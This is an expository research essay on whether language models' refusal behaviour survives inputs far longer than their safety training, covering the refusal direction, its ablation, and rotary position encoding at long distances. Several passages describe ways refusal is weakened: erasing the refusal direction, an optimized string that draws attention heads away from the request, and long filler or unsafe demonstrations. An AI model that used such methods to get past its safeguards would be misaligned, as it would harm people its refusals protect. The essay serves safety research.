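# Refusal representations at context lengths beyond safety training

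## Refusal, safety training and long inputs

A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to hold a conversation. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen answer most requests but decline some, such as a request for help making a poison, which researchers call refusal. Developers teach refusal by example, and where the lengths of the training examples are public, nearly all are short. These models now accept inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, enough to hold a long novel. Refusal learned on short prompts may not carry over to inputs a thousand times longer, and a failure there could have several causes.

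A token is the unit in which a model reads text: a common word, or a piece of a rarer one. The model turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The vector at a given token and layer is an activation. Each layer adds something to the vector and leaves the rest in place, so researchers speak of a residual stream running up through the layers above each token. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. Leaving out some details, a layer does this:

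$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The second step, the MLP, processes each token separately. Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. It adds to token $i$ a weighted average of vectors computed from token $i$ and all the tokens before it. The weights sum to one and come from comparing a "query" vector at token $i$ with a "key" vector at each of those tokens. Each layer contains a few dozen attention heads, which make these comparisons in parallel with different queries and keys.

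The model converts the final token's last-layer activation into probabilities for the next token. So to begin its answer with a refusal, the model must already have moved the relevant information from the request to the end of the prompt, whether the request is ten tokens back or a hundred thousand.

### What safety training changes

Models learn to refuse reliably in post-training, since pretraining, the long first phase of text prediction, is not enough on its own. Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, most commonly through direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. A model can learn to refuse at any of these stages.

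The developers of OLMo 3, an open model family, released intermediate versions, so the effect of each training stage can be measured. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares twelve of the 7-billion-parameter versions on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should refuse. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 3.0% in the ordinary chat branch and 8.9% in the branch built for long reasoning. DPO then raised the rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning lowered it again, to 3.9% in the chat branch and 7.6% in the reasoning branch. In this family, nearly all of the improvement occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning. This matters for long inputs because developers use different input lengths at different stages.

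### The refusal direction

Much research on the inside of language models rests on the idea that a model represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Models appear to represent many more features than their activations have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. It works because only a few features are active at any moment, and because their directions can be nearly perpendicular without being exactly so. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, accordingly write an activation as a sum,

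$$x = \sum_k a_k v_k + b + \epsilon,$$

where $v_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, $a_k$ its strength (zero for most features), $b$ a constant and $\epsilon$ whatever the sum fails to capture. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such a decomposition from a large stock of activations.

Because of superposition, a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction isn't quite perpendicular to it. A long document presumably activates many features that a one-line request does not, so readings taken at the end of each may differ for reasons unrelated to the feature being measured.

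Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction of this kind behind refusal. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, and used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find it. A chat model receives each instruction inside a template, with fixed markers before and after the user's words. The researchers recorded activations at the markers that follow the instruction, just before the answer begins. These tokens are identical in every prompt, so any difference between their activations must come from what attention has brought in from the instruction. For each layer $l$ and each marker position $i$ they took the mean activation over the harmful prompts, $\mu_i^{(l)}$, and over the harmless ones, $\nu_i^{(l)}$, and subtracted:

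$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

This gives one candidate per layer and position. With 32 further prompts of each kind they picked the candidate that best suppressed refusal when they removed it and best produced refusal when they added it, with little other change in behaviour. Scaled to length one, the winner is the refusal direction $\hat{r}$. The refusal component of an activation is the size of its projection onto that direction, a single number:

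$$c_i^{(l)} = \hat{r}^{\top} x_i^{(l)}$$

Without intervention, the models Arditi and colleagues tested refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers set the component along the refusal direction to zero throughout the network, the models largely stopped refusing. When they added the direction to the activations of harmless requests, the models refused those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. These results show that the direction has a causal effect on refusal. Removing it barely changed scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods. The researchers noted that their method of extracting the direction relies on several heuristics, and presented the work as closer to an existence proof.

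A smaller experiment in the same work bears more directly on long inputs. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal component at the last token. These heads normally attend mostly to the instruction. An optimized string of characters placed after the instruction drew that attention to itself, and the heads' contribution collapsed. A random string of the same length had much less effect. The experiment covers only one model and one string, but the dependence it shows ought to hold more widely. The refusal signal at the end of a prompt exists because certain heads attend to the request, so anything that weakens that attention could weaken the signal.

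The difference of means is still used, but with variations that affect how results compare. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) takes its readings at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth token from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. It reports cosine similarity, which is the refusal component divided by the norm of the activation vector. If the norm changes as inputs get longer, the cosine can change while the component stays the same, or the reverse. Either measure also needs a comparison with harmless inputs of the same length. If the readings for harmful and harmless inputs fall by the same amount, the separation that lets a model refuse one and answer the other is unchanged.

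### What the direction captures

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that more than one direction controls refusal. It used gradient descent to optimize a vector until adding it produced refusal and removing it stopped refusal, without disturbing answers to harmless prompts. This search found several directions that work independently of one another. It also found cones of directions, made by mixing a few basis vectors in positive proportions, in which every direction controls refusal. The difference of means finds only one direction among many, so a lower reading along it is evidence of a weaker refusal signal, but some of the signal could survive along directions that nobody measured.

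The reason for a refusal also matters. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical. Adding any of them raised refusal in almost the same way on both harmful and harmless prompts, but the style of refusal varied. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts it had other reasons to decline. For harmful requests, which are the concern here, a single number still looks like a fair summary of whether the model refuses, though it is a poor summary of the style of refusal.

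Refusal also seems to be spread across the network's layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing each layer's own version of the direction works just as well when the experimenter skips the layer where the direction has the strongest effect. No single layer is indispensable, at least in that model, so measuring only one layer can miss a signal that others still carry.

Researchers also dispute whether the refusal direction represents harm at all. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused. Each position yields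 its own direction, and adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In a longer account of the work, they report that deleting the closing markers makes a chat model refuse harmful instructions much less often, which suggests that refusal often forms at those last few tokens.

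The harm and refusal signals are connected. Yeo and colleagues separated features for harm from features for refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they turned down the harm features, the refusal features weakened too, with suppression rates of 0.48 and 0.51, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for randomly chosen features. *HARC* (2026) starts from the separation between harm and refusal and describes a training method that couples the two directions more tightly.

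These results suggest that the model represents harm at the request, and that attention carries this information to the end of the prompt, where the model turns it into refusal. The request and the end of the prompt are a handful of tokens apart in a short prompt but can be very far apart in a long one, and a model might still represent the harm at the request yet fail to refuse. A drop in the refusal component doesn't show which step failed.

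The most sceptical view is that such directions track the form of a request more than its danger. One experiment on nine models of up to 8 billion parameters combined commands and plain statements with dangerous and innocent subjects. Grammatical form had an effect about eight times as large as subject matter. The experiment derived its direction from stock phrases of refusal and agreement, with activations averaged over all tokens, whereas Arditi and colleagues compared harmful and harmless instructions at the end of the prompt. However, a direction built from matched pairs of commands behaved the same way, so the difference in method does not rule out the objection. In long inputs, grammar alone could shift a reading, because filler, the harmless text that experimenters add to make an input longer, tends to be articles or books, which consist mostly of statements.

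### The trained window and the safety-training length

The trained window and the safety-training length are easy to confuse. The trained window is the longest input the model saw in pretraining or in later training to extend its context. The safety-training length is the longest input on which the model learned to refuse. Advertised context lengths reflect the trained window, sometimes extended by adjustments when the model is run. Developers rarely publish the safety-training length, so it has to be inferred from what they disclose about each stage of training.

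Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team disclose more about their open model families than most developers do. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes Llama 3's training data, and *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a long-context series.

| Stage | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Longest inputs in pretraining | 128K tokens, extended from 8K | 262,144 tokens, extended in stages from 4,096 |
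| Supervised fine-tuning | 846 tokens on average; the 0.11% of examples classed as long average about 38,000 | up to 32,768 tokens, then a mixture of short and long examples up to 262,144 |
| Preference training | short inputs only; annotated examples average 1,042 tokens | up to 8,192 tokens |
| Longest input with a taught refusal | not stated | not stated |

The last row is the relevant one here, and the other rows give only indirect evidence of what belongs in it. Meta's averages for supervised examples describe its "helpfulness" mix, which excludes the safety data. Meta added safety examples for long inputs, in which the model behaves safely after a context full of demonstrations of unsafe behaviour, but did not report their lengths.

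For Qwen, 8,192 tokens is probably not quite the right figure for the length of safety training. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes the preference pairs of that stage as covering mathematics, coding, instruction-following and logic. Harmlessness was a criterion in a separate stage of reinforcement learning, where a reward model scored the answers. For Qwen2.5-Turbo, the long-context model of that release, Yang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on short instructions only. They said this was because long inputs make such training expensive and few reward models can judge answers to them. They did not say how long a short instruction could be, but in their account of supervised fine-tuning the same phrase covers anything up to 32,768 tokens. The long supervised examples could also contain refusals, but the tasks listed for them are summarization, retrieval, question answering,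 reasoning and coding.

Both teams had reason to think that preference training on short inputs was enough. Meta found that it did not reduce long-context performance if the supervised stage had gone well. Yang and colleagues found that it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LongBench-Chat, a test of answers to questions about long documents, from 7.32 to 8.08. But these results concern helpful answers, and a model could remain helpful on long inputs while failing to refuse harmful requests in them.

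Public safety datasets also contain relatively short examples, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed in *LongSafety*. They noted that earlier safety research had concentrated on short contexts, and to fill this gap they built a training set whose examples average 40,900 tokens. The companies behind the leading closed models disclose less than Meta or Alibaba. As far as is publicly known, none of them gives the distribution of lengths in its safety data, so the safety-training length of those models can only be guessed.

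A position can therefore be familiar to a model from pretraining but new to its safety training. Qwen2.5-1M, for example, saw many inputs longer than 100,000 tokens in pretraining and can read and use text at that position. If it never learned to refuse on inputs beyond, say, 32,000 tokens, it would have practised reading at token 100,000 without practising refusal there. Failures past the safety-training length but inside the trained window are more interesting than failures past the window, where a model may be unable to use the text at all and a missing refusal could be just one symptom of a general breakdown.

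### Four things that change as an input grows

Adding 50,000 tokens of filler to a harmful request of thirty tokens changes at least four things at once. If the model then refuses less often, attributing the drop to length does not identify which change or changes caused it.

**Positions and distances.** A long input places tokens at positions, and at distances from one another, that the model's safety training may never have included. Most current open models encode position by rotating query and key vectors (rotary position encoding, or RoPE), so that attention depends on the distance between tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the degradation beyond the training length to large distances that were absent from training. A positional shift is a change in activations caused by such unfamiliar distances. Refusal could conceivably degrade in the same way at distances that pretraining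 covered but safety training did not.

**The number of competing tokens.** Attention weights sum to one, so adding 50,000 tokens may leave less attention for the request, even if every position is familiar. Yang and colleagues treat this dilution as a separate problem from unfamiliar distances. They remap large distances to smaller ones, and they also sharpen the attention weights because attention over very long inputs can give too little weight to the key information.

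The **request distance** is the number of tokens between the harmful request and the point where the model starts to answer. It is independent of total length. If all the filler comes before the request, the distance stays at a few tokens, about what it was in safety training, but if all the filler comes after the request, the distance is 50,000 tokens. The heads that carry the refusal signal then have to attend to tokens much further back, even though the two inputs contain the same words.

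**The content of the added text.** Filler has a subject, a style and a grammatical form, and it may suggest its own task, such as summarizing the document. It may also be harmful. A long series of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests differs from a novel with the same number of tokens. Huang and colleagues sort long inputs by whether the harm lies in the question alone, in part of the surrounding text or in all of it. *LongSafety* (2025), a separate benchmark with the same name as their dataset, attributes unsafe answers to both the content and the length of the context.

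Ordinary tests of long inputs change all four together, so any of them, or a mixture, could explain a falling refusal rate. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the others still, by moving the request within an input of fixed length, replacing the filler with other text of the same length, or altering the position numbers without adding any words. Such experiments could show which of the four weakens refusal, and whether unfamiliar positions still have an effect when the other three are controlled. The remedy depends on the cause. Training on longer safety examples is an obvious response to unfamiliar positions, but it may do little about a signal that fades because too many tokens share the model's attention.

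## What rotary position encoding does at unfamiliar distances

Attention by itself carries almost no information about word order, because a head would give the earlier tokens the same scores if they were reordered. Designers have to add position to the model. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned one vector for each position, so they had no vectors for positions beyond the last one they learned. RoPE, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, rotates the queries and keys. The rotation is defined for any position number, so a model can process token 100,000 even if it was trained only on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. Whether it does so usefully depends on how the rotation affects attention scores.

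### From rotation to distance

Take an attention head whose queries and keys have $D = 128$ dimensions. RoPE groups the 128 numbers into 64 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position $m$ it turns the arrow of pair $j$ by the angle $m\theta_j$, where

$$\theta_j = b^{-2j/D}, \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, 63.$$

The constant $b$ is the base, originally 10,000. Pair 0 turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, with each token. Each later pair turns more slowly than the one before.

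Now let a query at position $m$ meet a key at position $n$. Write $q$ and $k$ for their arrows in one pair and $R(\phi)$ for a rotation by $\phi$. The pair's contribution to the attention score is the dot product of the two rotated arrows:

$$\big(R(m\theta)q\big)^{\top} R(n\theta)k = q^{\top}R(-m\theta)R(n\theta)k = q^{\top}R\big((n-m)\theta\big)k$$

The first step uses the fact that transposing a rotation reverses it, and the second that successive rotations add their angles. The two positions survive only as a difference. With $\Delta = m - n$ for the distance, the sum over all pairs is

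$$s(\Delta) = \sum_{j=0}^{63} A_j \cos(\Delta\theta_j + \phi_j).$$

Here $A_j$ is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and $\phi_j$ is the angle between them before any rotation. Both depend on the content of the tokens, while distance affects the sum only through $\Delta\theta_j$. The model divides this sum by $\sqrt{D}$, then uses softmax to convert the scores into attention weights.

RoPE rotates token 100,000 relative to token 99,990 by the same angles as token 20 relative to token 10. A high position number is therefore not in itself unfamiliar to a RoPE model. A longer input adds longer distances to the short ones already present.

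Li (2026) points out in the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* that the RoPE formula doesn't guarantee that attention between a given query and key fades with distance, despite the common claim that it does. Each cosine in the formula rises and falls periodically, so a head can attend strongly to a distant token, including one in a request, if the content of the two vectors is right.

### Pairs that never complete a turn

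Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, define the wavelength of a pair as the number of tokens it takes to rotate once:

$$\lambda_j = \frac{2\pi}{\theta_j} = 2\pi\, b^{2j/D}$$

The shortest wavelength is about six tokens, and the longest is tens of thousands or millions, depending on the base. The table shows the range for two settings. Llama 2 used a base of 10,000 and was trained on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. Llama 3 raised the base to 500,000, and most of its pretraining was on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens.

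| Pair | Wavelength, base 10,000 | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Wavelength, base 500,000 | Turns in 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 | 6.3 | 1,304 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 | 4,443 | 1.8 |
| 35 | 968 | 4.2 | 8,219 | 0.997 |
| 45 | 4,080 | 1.004 | 63,900 | 0.13 |
| 46 | 4,712 | 0.87 | 78,400 | 0.10 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 0.075 | 2.56 million | 0.003 |

In the Llama 2 setting, pair 45 barely completes a full turn, and the last 18 of the 64 pairs (46 to 63) never complete one. In the Llama 3 setting, pair 34 is the last to complete a turn, and the remaining 29 pairs never do.

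Greater distances produce no new angles for the fast pairs. Pair 0 has been through every angle hundreds of times by token 4,096. The slowest pair, with base 10,000, has turned only 27 degrees by then, and at a distance of 32,768 it will have turned 217. Training has shaped the queries and keys to give the right scores over the first 27 degrees of that pair's cosine, but it did not constrain the scores over the rest of the curve.

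In *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023) traced this failure to the slow pairs. In versions of Llama 2 that they fine-tuned with larger bases, the contribution of the first 92 dimensions (46 pairs) to attention scores stayed fairly stable as distance grew. The contribution of the last 36 dimensions varied widely, and it became abnormal at the same point where the model's predictions broke down.

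The number of incomplete pairs is a poor guide to how much damage to expect. Llama 3's larger base leaves more pairs incomplete than Llama 2's, but it also makes the slow pairs turn less as the input grows. Going from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens takes the slowest pair from 1 degree to 18 with Llama 3's base of 500,000, and from 54 degrees to more than two full turns with Llama 2's base of 10,000. The middle pairs still reach many new angles under the larger base. Pair 45, for example, goes from 46 degrees to two full turns.

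### How a few bad scores spoil the rest

*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first LLaMA models failed even on nearby text once past their trained window of 2,048 tokens. They failed to answer a question at position 3,000 when the evidence was at position 2,900, only 100 tokens away. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 7 to over 1,000, comparable to an untrained model.

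Chen and colleagues base their explanation on the formula for $s(\Delta)$, a sum of 64 cosines whose free amplitudes and phases let it fit almost any curve. Such a sum can stay small at every distance from 0 to 2,048 and become enormous just outside that range. When they fitted such sums to random values between −1 and 1 at distances within the range, nearly every fitted curve grew very large beyond it, and the one they plotted went past 8,000. Since all tokens share a fixed total of attention, a few distant tokens with extremely high scores can take the weight that should have gone to a nearby one.

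Filler that extends past the trained window could therefore interfere with a harmful request even when the request is at the very end of the input, where the request distance is short.

### Interpolation and YaRN

The obvious remedy is to train on longer inputs, and Chen and colleagues found it surprisingly slow. After more than 10,000 training steps on longer text, the usable window had grown from 2,048 tokens to 2,560. Position interpolation, the method they proposed instead, squeezes the new positions into the old range. If $L$ is the trained window and $L'$ the desired one, the model uses

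$$m' = \frac{mL}{L'}$$

in place of $m$. To stretch 2,048 tokens to 8,192, it treats position 6,000 as position 1,500. No pair then turns further than it did in training. The model does have to cope with fractional positions, but these lie between angles it already knows, and Chen and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error about 600 times tighter than the best available bound for extrapolation. Interpolation alone brought perplexity at 8,192 tokens below 20. With 1,000 steps of further training, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 32,768 tokens with a perplexity of 6.77, slightly better than its 7.20 at the original length, because it could now use the extra text.

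Interpolation also slows the fast pairs, which had no problem to begin with. In the example above, the angle between neighbouring tokens in pair 0 shrinks from 57 degrees to 14, so the model finds it harder to tell adjacent positions apart. An anonymous developer who posts as bloc97 suggested raising the base instead, which leaves pair 0 alone and slows the last pair as much as interpolation would. Peng and colleagues refined this into YaRN. They count the turns $r_j = L/\lambda_j$ that each pair makes within the trained window, and set a new speed

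$$\theta_j' = \big(1-\gamma(r_j)\big)\frac{\theta_j}{s} + \gamma(r_j)\,\theta_j, \qquad s = \frac{L'}{L},$$

where $\gamma$ rises in a straight line from 0 at one turn to 1 at 32 turns. For Llama 2 this leaves the 21 fastest pairs unchanged, slows the 18 incomplete pairs by the full factor $s$, and gives the 25 in between a mixture.

Besides changing the rotation angles, YaRN multiplies all attention scores by a constant before softmax, which concentrates the weights on the highest scores. For the Llama models the constant is $(0.1\ln s + 1)^2$, or about 1.6 for a sixteenfold extension ($s = 16$). Peng and colleagues found this formula experimentally, by choosing the values that gave the lowest perplexity. Qwen2.5-1M uses the same kind of sharpening to counter the dilution of attention.

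The method works well for predicting text. Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 400 steps on passages of 64,000 tokens with $s = 16$, and the model predicted text poorly at 131,072 tokens. They then set $s = 32$ and trained it for 200 more steps on passages of the same length. Its perplexity at 131,072 tokens was 2.37, lower than at any shorter length they reported, even though it had never trained on inputs that long.

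### What current models use

Interpolation is now rarely used by itself. Larger bases and YaRN remain common, but several recent models rotate only part of each vector, apply the rotation in only some layers, or omit it entirely. The table draws mainly on Li's survey. The data on Mellum2 come from *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), and the length of Kimi K3's window comes from *Kimi K3* (2026).

| Model | How it encodes position | Window |
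|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | RoPE, base 500,000 | 128K |
| Qwen3 | RoPE, base 1 million, extended with YaRN | 32K, or 131K with YaRN |
| Qwen3.6 | RoPE on part of each vector, base 10 million, in full-attention layers; the other layers use linear attention | 262K, or about 1M with YaRN |
| Mellum2 | YaRN in full-attention layers; unmodified RoPE in layers that see only nearby tokens | 131K, extended from 8K |
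| GLM-5 | RoPE on 64 dimensions, none on another 192; base 1 million | not given |
| Kimi K3 | no explicit encoding | 1M |

Linear attention keeps a fixed-size running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each new token with all of them. Kimi K3 uses it in 69 of 93 layers and keeps track of order through the gradual decay of older material in this summary. If its refusals weaken on long inputs, rotation angles cannot be the cause. Many closed models can't be placed in this table. For example, OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's position encoding, so using RoPE to explain its behaviour would be a guess.

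### Sink tokens and the clusters that support them

The actual effect inside a trained head involves the first token of the input and is more specific than exploding scores, which are a mathematical possibility.

Because attention weights must sum to one, a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. In most models the weight goes to the first token, called an attention sink, which is usually a marker with no meaning of its own. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in which a 15-billion-parameter model put 46.7% of its attention on the first token, averaged over all layers, and 83% in one layer. It also describes the experiments in which Xiao and colleagues discovered the pattern. When a model processing a continuous stream dropped the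 first few tokens from memory, its predictions collapsed, and keeping four of them restored performance.

Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, explain why an attention head attends to the first token by default and why this fails on long inputs. They studied mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with checks on OLMo 7B and Gemma 7B. They found that queries and keys form two tight clusters on roughly opposite sides of the origin, so an average query and key have a negative dot product. The first token's key is unusually short and sits near the origin, so its dot product with any query is close to zero, which is higher than the negative scores typical of other keys. When a query does find a relevant key, the two are roughly at right angles, and that key's score rises to a level comparable to the first token's.

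RoPE gradually breaks down the separation between query and key clusters. It rotates each point around the origin at 64 different speeds, so tight clusters spread out as positions increase. They stay apart up to the training length, but beyond it they drift towards the origin and overlap, and some queries and keys align by chance. Their scores exceed the attention sink's, so the head mixes in information from irrelevant tokens. In Llama 3, the sink's share of attention was stable up to the training length of 8,192 tokens, then fell sharply towards zero.

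Some invented numbers show how sensitive the sink is. If it scores 0 and 8,000 other keys score −10 each, the sink receives 73% of the weight. If the other keys score −5 instead, it receives less than 2%. With their scores still at −10, increasing the number of other keys to 80,000 also cuts the sink's share, to 22%, so dilution could produce some of the same decline without any change in the clusters. As a control, Wertheimer and colleagues also computed attention from the same queries and keys before rotation, and the sink's share stayed roughly constant at every length. This suggests that rotation causes most of the decline, at least in Llama 3.

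To test their account they trained small models from scratch on inputs of 4,096 tokens and scored them on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks such as finding a fact hidden in a long text. These are the results for 3 billion parameters:

| Method | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE | 46.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| RoPE on half the dimensions | 51.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with every pair completing a turn | 28.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
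| YaRN, applied after training | 43.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 |
| RoPE-ID | 44.9 | 43.4 | 42.0 |

RoPE-ID, their own design, rotates half of the dimensions, fast enough that even the slowest completes two turns during training. The unrotated half keeps the clusters apart, and the rotated half has already reached its maximum scatter in training. The version in the table also sharpens attention as inputs get longer, as YaRN does. Without the sharpening, its score at 16K was 22.0, which suggests how much dilution alone can lower the score.

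In the third row's model, every pair completes a turn within the training length, so no pair can meet a new angle, yet the model's score still falls by four fifths between 4K and 16K. Eliminating unfamiliar angles is evidently not enough to prevent this drop. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that small bases, which have the same effect on angles, kept perplexity under control far beyond the training length. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) calls this ability superficial, because a model whose base is too small can maintain low perplexity while losing the ability to retrieve information from far back in the text. Low perplexity on long inputs is therefore weak evidence that a model can still act on a particular sentence 50,000 tokens earlier.

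I think the clusters and the collapse of the sink are established for the models studied. I am less sure of Wertheimer and colleagues' claim that losing the sink causes the breakdown, because none of their experiments restored the sink while leaving the clusters scattered.

Work on gated attention suggests that attention heads need a way to do nothing, rather than a sink specifically. Rizwan and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues gave each head a gate that can shut off its output. Attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the model scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens with the gate, compared with 31.7 without it. Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the drop in first-token attention in their own models, but those had only about a million parameters.

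### The part of an activation that depends on position

Rotation acts on queries and keys inside attention, whereas the refusal component is a property of activations in the residual stream. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, looked at how position shows up there. They ran about 32,000 texts through a model and averaged the activations at each position $t$ and layer $l$. The average is the positional vector $p_t^{(l)}$, and whatever remains for a particular text is its semantic vector $c_t^{(l)}$:

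$$x_t^{(l)} = p_t^{(l)} + c_t^{(l)}, \qquad p_t^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{texts}} x_t^{(l)}$$

Any set of activations can be split this way, so the split proves nothing by itself. It becomes informative if changing the positional part changes what the model does.

Dong and colleagues continued pretraining TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) in six variants, all with a 2,048-token window. Some used RoPE, one used ALiBi (a penalty on attention that grows with distance) and some had no position encoding. Some could attend to all earlier tokens and others only to the last 512 or the last 80. Even the variants without an encoding developed distinct positional vectors. These formed in the first layer for the first few tokens, and positional information then spread from those tokens to later ones layer by layer. In the RoPE variant with full attention, removing the position-specific part from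 the first four tokens raised perplexity from 6 to over 1,000, while removing it from the next 250 or so made almost no difference.

The researchers then gave all six variants inputs of 8,192 tokens, four times the window. Only two kept a stable perplexity: the variant with RoPE and a 512-token view, and the one with no encoding and an 80-token view. In both, the positional vectors beyond token 2,048 closely resembled vectors from inside the window. In the other four, the vectors beyond that point quickly became unlike anything seen in training, and predictions failed.

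Two of these variants help separate the effect of position from that of dilution. Neither had position encoding, and their attention windows were limited to 80 and 512 tokens. These limits capped the number of tokens competing for attention, however long the input, yet only the 80-token variant continued to work on long inputs. Positional information spreads by at most one attention window per layer. Across TinyLlama's 22 layers, an 80-token window lets it reach 1,760 tokens, and every later position has the same positional vector. A 512-token window lets it reach past 11,000 tokens, so new vectors keep forming beyond the trained length. The failure therefore coincided with unfamiliar positional vectors, not with an increase in competing tokens.

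In the variant with full attention and no positional encoding, Dong and colleagues also replaced the positional vectors at a single early layer with stretched versions of familiar ones. Perplexity on books at 4,096 tokens fell from over 1,000 to 15.6, compared with 11.9 for the unmodified model at 2,048. The replacement worked much less well at 8,192 tokens, where perplexity was 73.8. This intervention is better evidence that positional vectors play a causal role than the correlation alone, but it comes from one small model without RoPE, and the researchers name the size of their models as the main limitation.

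The same variant lost its attention sinks past token 2,048. It has no rotation, so the scattering that Wertheimer and colleagues describe can't be the only way to lose a sink, and dropping RoPE, as Kimi K3 does, doesn't by itself rule out a positional shift.

### Distances the model already knows

Nearly all of these failures occur past the trained window, whereas the gap in safety training usually begins well inside it.

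Even within the training window, short distances occur more often than long ones. An input of 4,096 tokens contains 4,086 pairs of tokens at a distance of 10 but only 96 at a distance of 4,000, and training texts of 4,000 tokens or fewer contain none at that distance. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) found that this imbalance limits how much of their context models can use. A model trained on inputs of 4,000 tokens could use only about 1,400 of them effectively after 400 billion tokens of training. A model trained on inputs of 2,000 tokens needed about a trillion to reach the same effective length. Despite their different input lengths, the two models reached a given effective length after training on a similar number of token pairs at that distance.

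Some weaknesses may not depend on whether a distance is familiar. *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) proves that as inputs grow, a key that outscores another at one position may score lower at a different position. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) traces such reversals to the fast pairs, which have been through every angle many times. Over a long range of distances, their summed contribution behaves like random noise around zero. Weakening or strengthening the fast pairs in selected heads raised accuracy on some long-input tasks by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 25 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Those are the best results from a search over many settings, so they probably overstate what a setting chosen in advance would achieve. If the heads that carry the refusal signal suffer such reversals,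 filler could outscore a harmful request even at familiar distances.

Unfamiliar distances could explain a failure of refusal inside the trained window only if they were unfamiliar to safety training specifically. Suppose a model has a base of 500,000, a trained window of 131,072 tokens and no refusal examples longer than 8,192 tokens. Without further rescaling, 29 pairs don't complete a full turn within the refusal examples, and 15 of those don't complete one within the whole window either. The other 14 have gone through every angle in pretraining but only some angles in safety training. Fine-tuning on short examples could in principle adjust queries and keys in a way that works well at short distances and badly at long ones. But it starts from weights that already behave well across the window, and there is no reason to expect exploding attention scores or lost attention sinks at token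 50,000.

Chen and colleagues found that, with interpolation, a short period of training on ordinary text could adapt a model to a longer window, and that the choice of text hardly mattered. They took this to mean that the model was adjusting to the new positions rather than acquiring new knowledge. If refusal behaves like the rest of what a model knows, it might carry over to the longer window without further safety training.

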